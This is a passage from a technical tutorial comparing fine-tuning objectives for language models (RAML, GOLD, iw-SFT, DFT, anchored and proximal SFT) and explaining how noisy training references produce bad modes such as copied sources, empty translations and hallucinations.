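Here $r(y,y^*)$ is the reward of output $y$ when the reference is $y^*$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how spread out the target distribution is. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the reference, and RAML becomes ordinary likelihood training. At a very high temperature, every output is about equally probable.

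If the German sentence had only the four candidate translations, the targets would be as follows. The temperatures differ because the two rewards have different scales.

| Candidate | Target from edit distance, $\tau=0.9$ | Target from true reward, $\tau=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A. The reference | 93.3% | 55.7% |
| B. Good paraphrase | 3.3% | 43.3% |
| C. Reversed meaning | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| D. "I don't know" | 0.04% | 0.4% |

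With the true reward, the model learns that B is nearly as good as A, but with edit distance it learns to produce C, which tells tenants that the contract binds them, exactly as often as B, the correct paraphrase. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because B and C get equal weight at every temperature. RAML gets all its information about the other outputs from the reward, so every fault in the reward carries over to its targets.

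The training loss is the likelihood loss averaged over the new targets:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RAML}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D}\;\sum_y q(y\mid y^*)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

In practice the developer draws one output from $q$ at each step and trains on it as if it were the reference. The model doesn't have to generate anything during training, and $q$ stays fixed while the model changes, so Norouzi and colleagues could start from randomly initialised models.

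### The two KL directions

RAML has a close relation to reinforcement learning. The entropy of a distribution, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how spread out it is. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward plus $\tau H(p)$, where $p$ is the model's distribution, so it rewards the model for keeping its options open. Substituting the definition of $q$ into the KL divergence gives

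$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=-H(p)-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p}[r]+\log Z=-\frac1\tau\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim p}[r]+\tau H(p)\Big)+\log Z$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on the model, maximising the regularised reward is the same as minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. RAML minimises the divergence in the other direction:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)-H(q)$$

The sum is the RAML loss, and $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model either. Both divergences are zero only when $p=q$, so the two methods have the same ideal solution. Norouzi and colleagues show that the gap between the two objectives is a difference of two variances, which shrinks as the regularisation gets stronger.

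However, real models don't match $q$ exactly, and then the direction matters. This example uses the target built from the true reward, with two invented models:

| | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Expected true reward | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, RAML | 1.32 | 0.46 |

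Model 4 scores better under RAML, even though it gives a useless or false translation 40% of the time. Model 3 almost never produces B, which has 43% of the target probability, and RAML's direction of KL divergence penalises that omission heavily. Model 3 scores better under reinforcement learning, whose direction mostly penalises outputs that the model produces but that have little or no probability under the target. So even targets built from a perfect reward don't guarantee a high expected reward when the model fits them badly.

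### Sampling by edit distance

The sum in $Z$ runs over every possible string, so a developer can't draw from $q$ by listing them. With negative edit distance as the reward, all strings at the same distance from the reference have the same probability, which makes sampling much easier. For a reference of $m$ tokens and a vocabulary of $v$, the procedure is:

1. For each distance $e$ from 0 to $2m$, estimate how many strings lie at that distance:

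$$c(e,m)=\sum_{s=0}^{m}\binom{m}{s}\binom{m+e-2s}{e-s}\,v^{e}$$

   Here $s$ is the number of substitutions, and the other $e-s$ edits are insertions. A deletion counts as a substitution by an empty token.

2. Multiply each count by $\exp(-e/\tau)$ and divide by the total, which gives a probability for each distance.
3. Draw a distance from these probabilities.
4. Make that many random edits to the reference, choosing new tokens uniformly from the vocabulary.
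5. Take an ordinary likelihood step on the result.

A seven-word reference with a 30,000-word vocabulary has 15 × 30,000 = 450,000 neighbours at distance one. At $\tau=0.9$, each has about a third of the reference's weight, so together they outweigh it by about 148,000 to 1. The 93% for candidate A holds only when there are four possible outputs. If the sampler drew from all strings, it would almost never return the reference, and nearly all its outputs would be nonsense.

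Norouzi and colleagues report milder behaviour for sequences of 20 tokens. More than 60% of their samples are unchanged at a temperature of 0.6, while at 0.9 nearly all have edits, often between five and nine. But with the 61 speech sounds in their first experiment, the formula as printed would leave under 1% of samples unchanged at 0.6. Their temperatures probably use a different scale for the distance, so anyone reusing them should check how many edits they produce.

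The first experiment used TIMIT, a set of recorded American English sentences. The model transcribes speech sounds, or phones, and the phone error rate is the number of edits needed to correct the transcript, relative to its length. Over four training runs, the test error averaged 22.18% with likelihood training, 19.89% with RAML at a temperature of 0.9, and 20.41% with RAML at 1.0. The second experiment used the 36 million sentence pairs of WMT'14, an English–French translation benchmark. Average BLEU was 36.50 with likelihood training, 36.91 with RAML at 0.85, and 36.57 with RAML at 0.95. This gain is small, and it comes from the best of five temperatures compared on the test set.

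Partial credit for nearly correct outputs plausibly explains these gains in speech, where the phone error rate is itself based on edit distance and the reward therefore matched the test. It can't fully explain the gains in translation, where Norouzi and colleagues allowed only substitutions to save compute. At each position, the target then independently keeps the reference word with some fixed probability or replaces it with a random one. "Agreement" is no more likely than "banana" to replace "contract", so the model learns nothing about which paraphrases are good.

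RAML's results could also have two simpler explanations. Giving every other word a little probability, as label smoothing does, keeps a model from becoming overconfident. The model also practises continuing prefixes that contain mistakes, as it must in use. The experiments compare RAML only with plain likelihood training, so they don't separate these effects from any benefit of the reward.

### RAML as weighted likelihood training

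RAML also belongs to a wider family of methods. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives the general form of reward-weighted SFT, in which a source $\mu$ supplies outputs and each output with a positive reward $R$ counts in proportion to it:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\sum_{y:\,R(y)>0}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

Maximising this fits the model to a target proportional to $\mu(y)R(y)$. If $\mu$ is uniform over all strings and $R=\exp(r/\tau)$, the target is $q$ and the method is RAML. If $\mu$ is a language model and $R$ is 0 or 1, the method is SFT on filtered outputs.

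A uniform source is a poor choice for text because most strings are nonsense. Suppose Model 1 supplies the candidates instead, and edit distance still sets the weights at $\tau=0.9$. The target becomes 95.3% A, 4.3% B and 0.4% C. Edit distance gives B and C the same weight, but B is ten times as probable because Model 1 produces it ten times as often. If Model 2 supplies the candidates, C is ten times as probable as B.

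The same target is the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the starting model, the usual setup for language models. The starting model's probabilities therefore act as a second reward. They compensate for a weak score when they reflect quality that the score misses, but make the target worse when they share the score's faults or add new ones. The weighting methods below rely almost entirely on the model's probabilities.

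### GOLD: likely tokens count for more

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) addresses a problem with likelihood training that the KL example illustrates. Likelihood training requires recall, meaning that the model must give some probability to everything people wrote, but readers judge precision, meaning whether the model's outputs are good. The paper's algorithm, GOLD, gives up some recall for precision by putting more weight on reference tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

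They derive it from importance sampling, which corrects an average over one source of data so that it estimates the average over another. To estimate the policy gradient from human references, each token should have a weight of the model's probability divided by the human writer's. Nobody knows the human probabilities, so Pang and He treat every training example as equally probable, and the denominator becomes a constant that they can drop. They also use the probability of the current token alone, because multiplying over all earlier tokens made training sensitive to its settings. The resulting gradient is

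$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D}\sum_t\;\max\{u,\tilde\pi(y^*_t)\}\;\hat Q_t\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is a recent copy of the model. (From here on, $\pi(y^*_t)$ is short for the probability of the reference token given the input and the tokens before it.) The floor $u$, at most 0.2 in their experiments, keeps unlikely tokens from disappearing altogether. The return $\hat Q_t$ is the reward collected from token $t$ onwards. In the simplest version every reference earns the same reward. In the version that did best overall, GOLD-s, the reward for each token is its probability under a model already trained by maximum likelihood, so references that the trained model finds predictable earn more.

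On the task of writing a question about a passage, BLEU rose from 14.23 with likelihood training to 16.10 with GOLD-s. The version with equal rewards reached 14.96, so less than half of the gain came from the token weights and the rest from the predicted quality of the references. On news summaries, equal rewards made almost no difference. Fine-tuning the likelihood-trained question model with a policy gradient on BLEU reached only 14.55. On German–English translation, BLEU with a newer architecture rose from 34.64 to 35.45.

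Human judges agreed with the metrics. Crowd workers compared 200 pairs of generated questions and preferred GOLD's in 38% of cases and the likelihood-trained model's in 28.5%, with the rest tied. The margins for two summarisation tasks were similar. In another test, the likelihood-trained model's questions got worse once they exceeded 14 words, while GOLD's stayed about the same in quality.

GOLD raised perplexity on held-out questions from 29 to 158, which means it gives many human questions very low probability, but the questions it writes are better. The gain was much larger when the models sampled at random than when they took the most likely token each time. With sampling from the top 20 tokens, GOLD-s scored 15.38 on the development set, compared with 10.08 for likelihood training. With the most likely token, the scores were 16.06 and 14.13. A likelihood-trained model gives a little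 probability to each of many poor continuations, and random sampling sometimes picks one. Pang and He think one good output is enough for most tasks, but they warn that in open-ended dialogue GOLD may end up producing a single common reply.

### Importance-weighted SFT

The importance-weighted variant of SFT, or iw-SFT, uses the same correction where the data source is a known model. The lower bound behind SFT on filtered data loosens as the model moves away from the source $\pi_0$, so Qin and Springenberg apply the inequality $z\ge1+\log z$ to the ratio between the model and a recent copy of itself, $\tilde\pi$, instead of the ratio between the model and the source:

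$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\frac{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]+\text{constant}$$

This bound is exact when the model equals its recent copy, so updating the copy keeps the bound tight. The weight on each output is the factor by which the model's probability of producing it has changed since the data were generated.

In the two-lever example, the model pulls the always-rewarded right lever two thirds of the time after ordinary SFT. Reweighting the same data using that model raises the figure to 80%, and another round raises it to 89%. Training on fresh data from each new model would give the same figures, but reweighting doesn't require generating any. In practice, large ratios make training unstable, so the method clips them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives the original range as 0.2 to 1.8. With that range, the lever model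 stops improving at about 95%. Reweighting also can't help with outputs that are missing from the data.

Qin and Springenberg (2025) report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 exam with this method, against 56.7% for s1.1, which used ordinary SFT. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the difference is three questions out of 30. Wu and colleagues ran iw-SFT on five other models. Its average score was higher than ordinary SFT's for four of them, by half a point to 16 points, and slightly lower for the fifth.

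### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues call their own method dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). It is the one that cancels the 1/probability weight hidden in the likelihood gradient. The loss for one training pair is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*_t)\big]\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the bracketed number as a constant during differentiation. The gradient is then $-\sum_t\nabla\pi_\theta(y^*_t)$, so DFT maximises the sum of the reference tokens' probabilities, whereas likelihood training maximises the sum of their log-probabilities.

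That small change alters the optimal solution. Suppose 60% of translators render "Vertrag" as "contract" and 40% as "agreement". A model trained by likelihood does best by matching the 60/40 split. DFT maximises 0.6 times the probability of "contract" plus 0.4 times the probability of "agreement", which is highest when "contract" gets all the probability. DFT therefore learns the most common choice and drops the others, even though they are equally correct.

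On five mathematics benchmarks, DFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9 to 31.6, while SFT on the same 100,000 solutions reached 18.0. Wu and colleagues derive the weight for whole outputs, but it works only when applied to each token separately. Weighting each solution by its full probability left the average at 15.8, because the probability of a long solution is so small that almost no training signal remains. DFT's improvement therefore comes more from which tokens the model learns from than from the argument about whole outputs. After DFT training, the least likely tokens were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

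One experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that part of the gain comes from a sharper distribution. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four solutions to each of 100,000 problems and kept about 140,000 that reached the right answer. Ordinary SFT on these gave an average of 24.0, compared with 35.4 for DFT and 32.0 for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Because the model had written the solutions itself, they contained little that was new to it. Likelihood training on a model's own samples largely reproduces the model, including its tail of unlikely tokens, whereas DFT removes that tail. Wu and colleagues also tested by sampling at a temperature of 1.0, where a long tail does the most damage, as Pang and He's results show.

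### Anchored and proximal fine-tuning

DFT can feed on itself. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, becomes likelier and gets a larger weight still, while unlikely tokens fade from the training signal. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that this makes the model drift away from its starting point, and they add a penalty to hold it back:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ASFT}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

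Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $s$ is the input plus the tokens so far, and $\lambda$ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The divergence has the same direction as RAML's, so it penalises the model for giving low probability to tokens that the starting model gave high probability. This makes it well suited to DFT, which tends to reduce the probability of alternatives.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* limits the speed of change instead. It borrows a device from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and maximises

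$$\mathbb E_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\min\{\rho_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\}\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^*_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^*_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a copy of the model from a few steps earlier and $\epsilon$ is 0.28. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 28% since the last copy, its gradient is zero until the next one.

The table compares two reference tokens, one with probability 0.01 and one with 0.9. The weight multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t)$. Multiplying the weight by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, gives the gradient with respect to the token's own logit (its score before the softmax).

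| Method | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0.9 | Push at 0.01 | Push at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| GOLD (floor 0.1, equal returns) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| iw-SFT (both tokens at 0.3 in the source) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.198 | 0.18 |
| DFT, and the DFT part of anchored SFT | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| Proximal SFT, just after a new copy | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

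Likelihood training pushes the unlikely token ten times as hard as the likely one, and DFT does almost exactly the reverse. With its floor, GOLD pushes both about equally. Proximal SFT starts out like likelihood training but can't move the unlikely token far at once. If no step overshoots the limit, raising that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 takes at least 19 copies. The likely token never reaches the limit, since even a probability of 1 would be a rise of only 11%. Unlike DFT, which may never start learning something surprising, proximal SFT will eventually learn it if the data keep repeating it.

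### Results outside mathematics

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on medicine and coding, with 10,000 training examples, and on mathematics, with 100,000. The figures are average scores.

| Method | Medicine (LLaMA-2-7B) | Coding (LLaMA-2-7B) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.4 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 27.0 | 30.5 |

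DFT helped in mathematics but left the model worse than it started in medicine and coding. (The paper gives DFT's medical average as both 29.2 and 26.0, but either is below the starting model's.) Adding the anchor reversed the decline and came close to a full reinforcement-learning run, which scored 42.3 on the medical questions. Adding the same kind of penalty to ordinary SFT lowered its medical score to 31.0. DFT and the penalty therefore each did harm on their own, but together they scored nearly nine points higher than SFT. Preventing drift explains why anchored SFT beats DFT, but it doesn't obviously explain why it beats SFT by so much. In mathematics, anchored SFT had a small advantage over DFT with less data, but DFT was slightly ahead with 30,000 examples. The anchor also raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, though a version that trains only a small set of added parameters avoided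 most of the increase.

Proximal SFT aims to teach a model a new skill without losing old ones. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematical reasoning, and SFT and proximal SFT gave similar mathematics scores, 48.0 and 47.0. But on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the model's score fell from 73.9 to 54.4 with SFT and only to 73.0 with proximal SFT. Much of that difference comes from step size. When they cut SFT's learning rate to a quarter, the IFEval score recovered to 68.9 and the mathematics scores barely fell. A developer worried about lost skills should therefore try a lower learning rate before a new loss.

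In that setting, DFT scored 10.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 11.3% for the untrained model and 22.1% for SFT. But Wu and colleagues found that DFT beat SFT by nine points on average when they trained a different Qwen model on a similar set of long solutions. The two studies differ in the model, the amount of training and the maximum answer length (4,096 tokens in one and 10,240 in the other), so the cause is uncertain. One likely factor is that long reasoning depends on words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and DFT gives these words very little weight if the starting model rarely writes them. Proximal SFT clipped these tokens most, which means that their probability was rising fastest.

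### When likely outputs are better outputs

GOLD and DFT both use the model's confidence as a proxy for quality. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this premise directly, in work that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They study a family of losses with one adjustable number, $\alpha$:

$$f^\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},\qquad\text{push on the reference token's score}=p^\alpha(1-p)$$

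As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this loss becomes the likelihood loss, and at $\alpha=1$ it has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient with respect to a token's logit is largest when the token's probability is $p=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so raising $\alpha$ shifts the largest updates from unlikely tokens to likely ones. The peak is at $p=0.5$ for $\alpha=1$ and at about $p=0.91$ for $\alpha=10$.

Their measure of how well a model knows a subject is the average probability it gives to the reference tokens before any fine-tuning. The outcome follows this measure closely:

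| Training task | Average probability beforehand | Model | Score, likelihood loss | Score, DFT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Figfont puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The researchers chose figfont puzzles, which use words drawn in large letters made of smaller characters, as a task that pretraining had not covered. None of the four models trained on them with DFT's loss solved a single one. The likelihood loss also did better in translation for languages with little training data, where developers most need fine-tuning to work. In mathematics, DFT's lead grew as Li and colleagues moved from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one. On general instructions, too, the likelihood loss worked better for the smallest model and DFT's loss worked better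 for the largest.

A further experiment found that, in mathematics, most of the deficit from likelihood training came from the least likely 10% of reference tokens. Keeping the ordinary likelihood loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 38.2, slightly above its score with DFT's loss. So in a subject the model knows well, nearly all the benefit of reweighting comes from ignoring a small group of tokens, and the exact shape of the weight matters little.

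Li and colleagues also prove that the better loss switches between the two extremes, but under narrow assumptions. The proof assumes a weak model that predicts uniformly over the vocabulary, and it compares only how fast each loss reduces errors at the very start of training. Their experiments are better evidence, and they agree with Wu and colleagues' own test on factual questions from Wikipedia, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

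Before choosing a loss, a developer can run the starting model over the training references and look at the average probability it gives them. This check is easy and useful, but Li and colleagues warn that a model can be confident and wrong. Model 2 gives the translation with the reversed meaning a probability of 0.50 and the good paraphrase 0.05. If each appeared once as a reference in the training data, a weight based on the probability of the whole output would count the reversed translation ten times as heavily as the good paraphrase.

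A reference token might have a probability of 0.01 for at least three reasons. The reference may be wrong, for example because the translator missed the "nicht". The token may be one of many good wordings, such as "agreement" where the model gave "contract" a higher probability. Or it may be correct but new to the model, such as a legal term that wasn't in its training data. Giving the token less weight protects the model from the error in the first case and does little harm in the second, but in the third it discards what the developer wanted the model to learn. DFT gives all three tokens the same weight because it uses only their probability. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the model, such as the source text, a second reference or a person who reads German.

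## Wrong and unsupported outputs in the training set

Likelihood training treats every reference as correct, so a model learns from bad references as it does from good ones. The harm depends on how common the errors are and how much they vary. A rare error that takes the same form every time can do more harm than a common one that differs each time. Some correct references are also harmful because they depend on facts the model doesn't have.

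### When noise becomes the likeliest output

A model that fits its training data perfectly produces each output as often as it appears in the data. If 2% of the references are bad, 2% of the model's samples will be bad too, which a developer might accept. But translation systems usually search for the most probable output, called the mode, instead of sampling, and the mode can be a bad output even when few of the references are bad.

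Suppose that 2% of the training pairs for "Der Vertrag gilt nicht für Mieter" copy the German sentence instead of translating it, and the other 98% are spread evenly over 100 correct English paraphrases. Each paraphrase then has a probability of 0.98%, less than half that of the copy. A perfectly trained model will copy the German 2% of the time if its outputs are sampled, but every time if an exact search is used to find the most likely output.

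More generally, let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the references spread evenly over $k$ bad outputs and the rest over $N$ good ones. A bad output is the mode when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{k}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \varepsilon>\frac{k}{N+k}$$

With one bad output and 100 good ones, the bad output becomes the mode at a noise rate of just under 1%. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) give two examples with ten bad outputs each. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the noise rate has to exceed one third. For a scientific abstract with 2<sup>100</sup> good versions, a rate of about 8 × 10<sup>−30</sup> is enough. Open-ended tasks are therefore the most vulnerable to this problem. A bigger or better-trained model doesn't help, because the example already assumes a model that matches the training distribution perfectly. A hacked solution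 that passes a filter, or a bad reply that users rate highly by mistake, can become the mode in the same way.

Varied noise has the opposite effect. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, the training data are 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelt. Samples from a perfect model contain ten mistakes on average, and only about 0.003% have none. (The paper gives this last figure as 10<sup>−100</sup>, which is the probability that every word is misspelt.) Yet the mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

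### Copied sources and web noise

Translation systems rarely search exactly. They use beam search, which builds a translation one token at a time and keeps only the $k$ most probable partial translations at each step. This happens to give some protection against outputting the copy. If half of the 100 paraphrases begin with "The", that first word has a probability of 49%, while "Der" has only 2%, so a narrow beam drops the copy immediately. A wide beam may keep it, and after "Der Vertrag gilt" the rest of the copy is almost certain.

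Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in real systems in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. In standard English–German and English–French training sets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the targets were largely copies of the source. The English–French model gave the first copied word a low probability that matched the rate of copying in the data, but after three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying. Copies made up 2.6% of its translations with a beam size of 1 and 3.5% with a beam size of 20.

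Ott and colleagues then added copies to a clean English–German training set. Replacing 1% of the targets with copies lowered BLEU by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. At 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every beam width above 1. When they sampled from these models instead, exact and partial copies together appeared about as often as copies did in the training data. These results are good evidence that, as in the example, sampling reproduces the noise rate and a wider search amplifies it. They also point out that even a perfect model may return a copy.

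Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, compared copying with other faults. They trained German–English systems on a clean corpus of about 83 million words per language, plus noise equal to 5% to 100% of the corpus. Without noise, the neural system scored 27.2 BLEU.

| Added noise | BLEU, noise at 5% of the clean corpus | BLEU, noise at 100% |
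|---|---|---|
| English sentences paired with the wrong German ones | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| English words in random order | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| French targets instead of English | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| German source copied as the target | 17.6 | 3.2 |
| Unfiltered text from a web crawl | 27.4 | 17.3 |

Copying did far more damage than any other artificial fault. When copies equal to 20% of the clean corpus were added, they made up only a sixth of all training pairs, but 60% of the network's translations were exact copies of the source. Mismatched sentences lowered the score by only 1.9 BLEU even when they were half the data, because no single wrong sentence gained much probability. Copying is also a simple rule that applies to every input, so a network can learn it from relatively few examples, whereas random mismatches contain no rule to learn.

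Khayrallah and Koehn also checked 200 pairs from the web crawl by hand. Only 23% were acceptable, 41% were mismatched, 20% had both sides in the same language and 4% were untranslated. Mismatched pairs were the most common fault, but they did far less harm than the much rarer untranslated pairs, in which the source text was copied. An older type of system, which assembled translations from a statistical table of phrases, gained 1.2 BLEU when the crawl was added to its training data, while the neural system lost 9.9. Developers who had learned from the older systems that more data always helps had to start filtering it.

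Pretrained language models cope much better with random mismatches. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced references in English–French training data with unrelated sentences. With 40% of the references replaced, BLEU for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell only from 52.0 to 50.4, while the much smaller and older GPT-2 dropped from 5.1 to 1.8. Llama-2 had learned most of what it needed for translation before fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that 32 examples are enough for Llama-2 to match general-purpose chat models of similar size across 11 translation directions.

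But because a model needs so few examples, it can also pick up a consistent flaw quickly. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 only on translation into English and then asked it to translate English into other languages, it often repeated the English sentence. It had learned to write English whatever the instruction, even though none of its training examples were copies. Training on machine-translated references also lowered translation quality, though less so for languages that were rare in pretraining.

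### Empty translations

The most extreme bad mode is an empty output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search to find the outputs to which translation models assign the highest probability. Because adding a token can only lower an output's probability, the algorithm drops a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. This makes an otherwise impossible search feasible.

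Exact search with an English–German model on 2,169 English sentences showed that the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search with a beam of 10. Beam search missed the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences, and the system worked because of these search errors. A larger and better model still gave the empty output the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the original model did so almost every time.

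An empty output can be more probable than a good translation even when its own probability is very low. If a model gives each word of a good 40-word translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 5,000 is more probable than that, although a user who sampled from the model would hardly ever see one. Yoshida and colleagues found that in a Chinese–English model, the probability of an empty output fell as the source got longer, but much more slowly than that of any one good translation.

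This supports the idea that variety among good outputs makes the mode bad, but it doesn't prove that empty references in the training data caused it. A network that spreads its probability too widely could produce the same result from clean data. Stahlberg and Byrne describe the cause as a bias towards short outputs and list several explanations from other researchers, including poor calibration and the way models assign probability one token at a time.

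A comparison between tasks also points to the variety of acceptable outputs as a cause. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) found that wide beams harm translation but not grammar correction, which usually has only one or two right answers, even though both tasks used the same architecture. The language model LLaMA-7B fits this pattern. Yoshida and colleagues found that its most likely response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For two versions fine-tuned on full responses, the most likely response was empty for only 16% and 7.7% of instructions. But for 46 of the prompts, the most likely response from one of these versions, Alpaca, was a placeholder meaning "no output", presumably left over from its training data.

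Even when a model's most likely output is bad, its most likely output of a given length can be good. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most likely translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length was sufficient. Banning very short outputs is less effective. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many were only slightly longer than that.

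### Hallucinations that test scores miss

In translation, a hallucination is an output that has little or nothing to do with the source, however fluent it is. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed that different patterns of noise in the training data cause different kinds of hallucination. They added 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12% of the total, to 160,000 German–English pairs. They scored each model on a normal test set and examined its translations of 21 further sentences by hand.

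| Noise pattern | Test BLEU | Translations of the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong target | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 wrong targets, each repeated with 1,000 different sources | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them word-for-word training targets |
| 21 sources, each repeated with 1,000 different wrong targets | 34.03 | 16 were repetitive loops |
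| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | All 21 reproduced the wrong target |

Three of the four noisy models had slightly higher BLEU scores than the clean one on the test set, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have found nothing wrong. The repeated targets are the most worrying pattern because the model had never seen the 21 test sources. It translated a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as one about a football player's victory. Each repeated target made up only about 0.6% of the training data, but its wording was always the same, while good translations vary. In the last two patterns, the training data contained the 21 sources with wrong targets, so those failures show memorisation more than a general fault.

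The noise can also multiply when one model's outputs train another. Raunak and colleagues had each model retranslate the original 160,000 German sentences, as a developer would for distillation. An automatic detector flagged 41 likely hallucinations among the human targets, 120 among the clean model's translations and 688 among those of the model trained with repeated targets. The detector is rough and misses most repetitive loops. Still, it flagged about as many translations from each of the other three noisy models as from the clean one, which again suggests that repeated wrong targets are the main danger.

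### Filtering and robust losses

The obvious remedy is to remove the bad pairs. Ott and colleagues trained a model on a small clean corpus, used it to score a training set of 5.9 million pairs, and kept about 4 million. They also blocked translations that shared at least half of their words with the source. Together these steps improved the best BLEU by 0.5 and largely stopped wide beams from making translations worse. But the filtering discarded almost a third of the data, some of it surely good. Simple rules can also remove good pairs. Khayrallah and Koehn point out that some identical pairs are correct, such as country names that two languages spell the same way, and near-copies are even harder to judge.

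Robust losses keep all the data but reduce the influence of suspicious examples. Raunak and colleagues suggest loss truncation, which ignores the examples with the highest loss. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* lists mean absolute error and generalised cross-entropy, two other options from work on mislabelled images. Both belong to the family of losses that Li and colleagues tested on language models, and mean absolute error has the same gradient as DFT, up to a constant. These two losses can therefore also keep a model from learning correct facts that are new to it.

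They can also fail against the most dangerous noise. In the example with 100 paraphrases, a fully trained model has a loss of −log 0.02 ≈ 3.9 on the copied sentence and −log 0.0098 ≈ 4.6 on each correct translation, so loss truncation would throw out the correct translations first. The same would happen with any bad mode, because the mode is by definition the output with the lowest loss.

A filter based on loss works best early in training, when clean examples tend to have lower losses than noisy ones because the model has not yet learned the noise. Early stopping aims to end training before the model learns it. In Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments with copied targets, translation quality on held-out text rose at first and then fell as the model learned to copy. But early stopping needs a clean validation set that reveals the problem, and Raunak and colleagues' results show that an ordinary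 test set may not.

### Correct answers that the model doesn't know

A correct reference answer can also cause errors. Suppose a training example asks where a place called Benedict is, and the reference gives the right answer, Hubbard County. If nothing in pretraining supports that answer, the model can lower its loss only by memorising the question and its answer or by giving more probability to specific answers it has no evidence for. Researchers had long suspected that such training teaches a language model to make things up.

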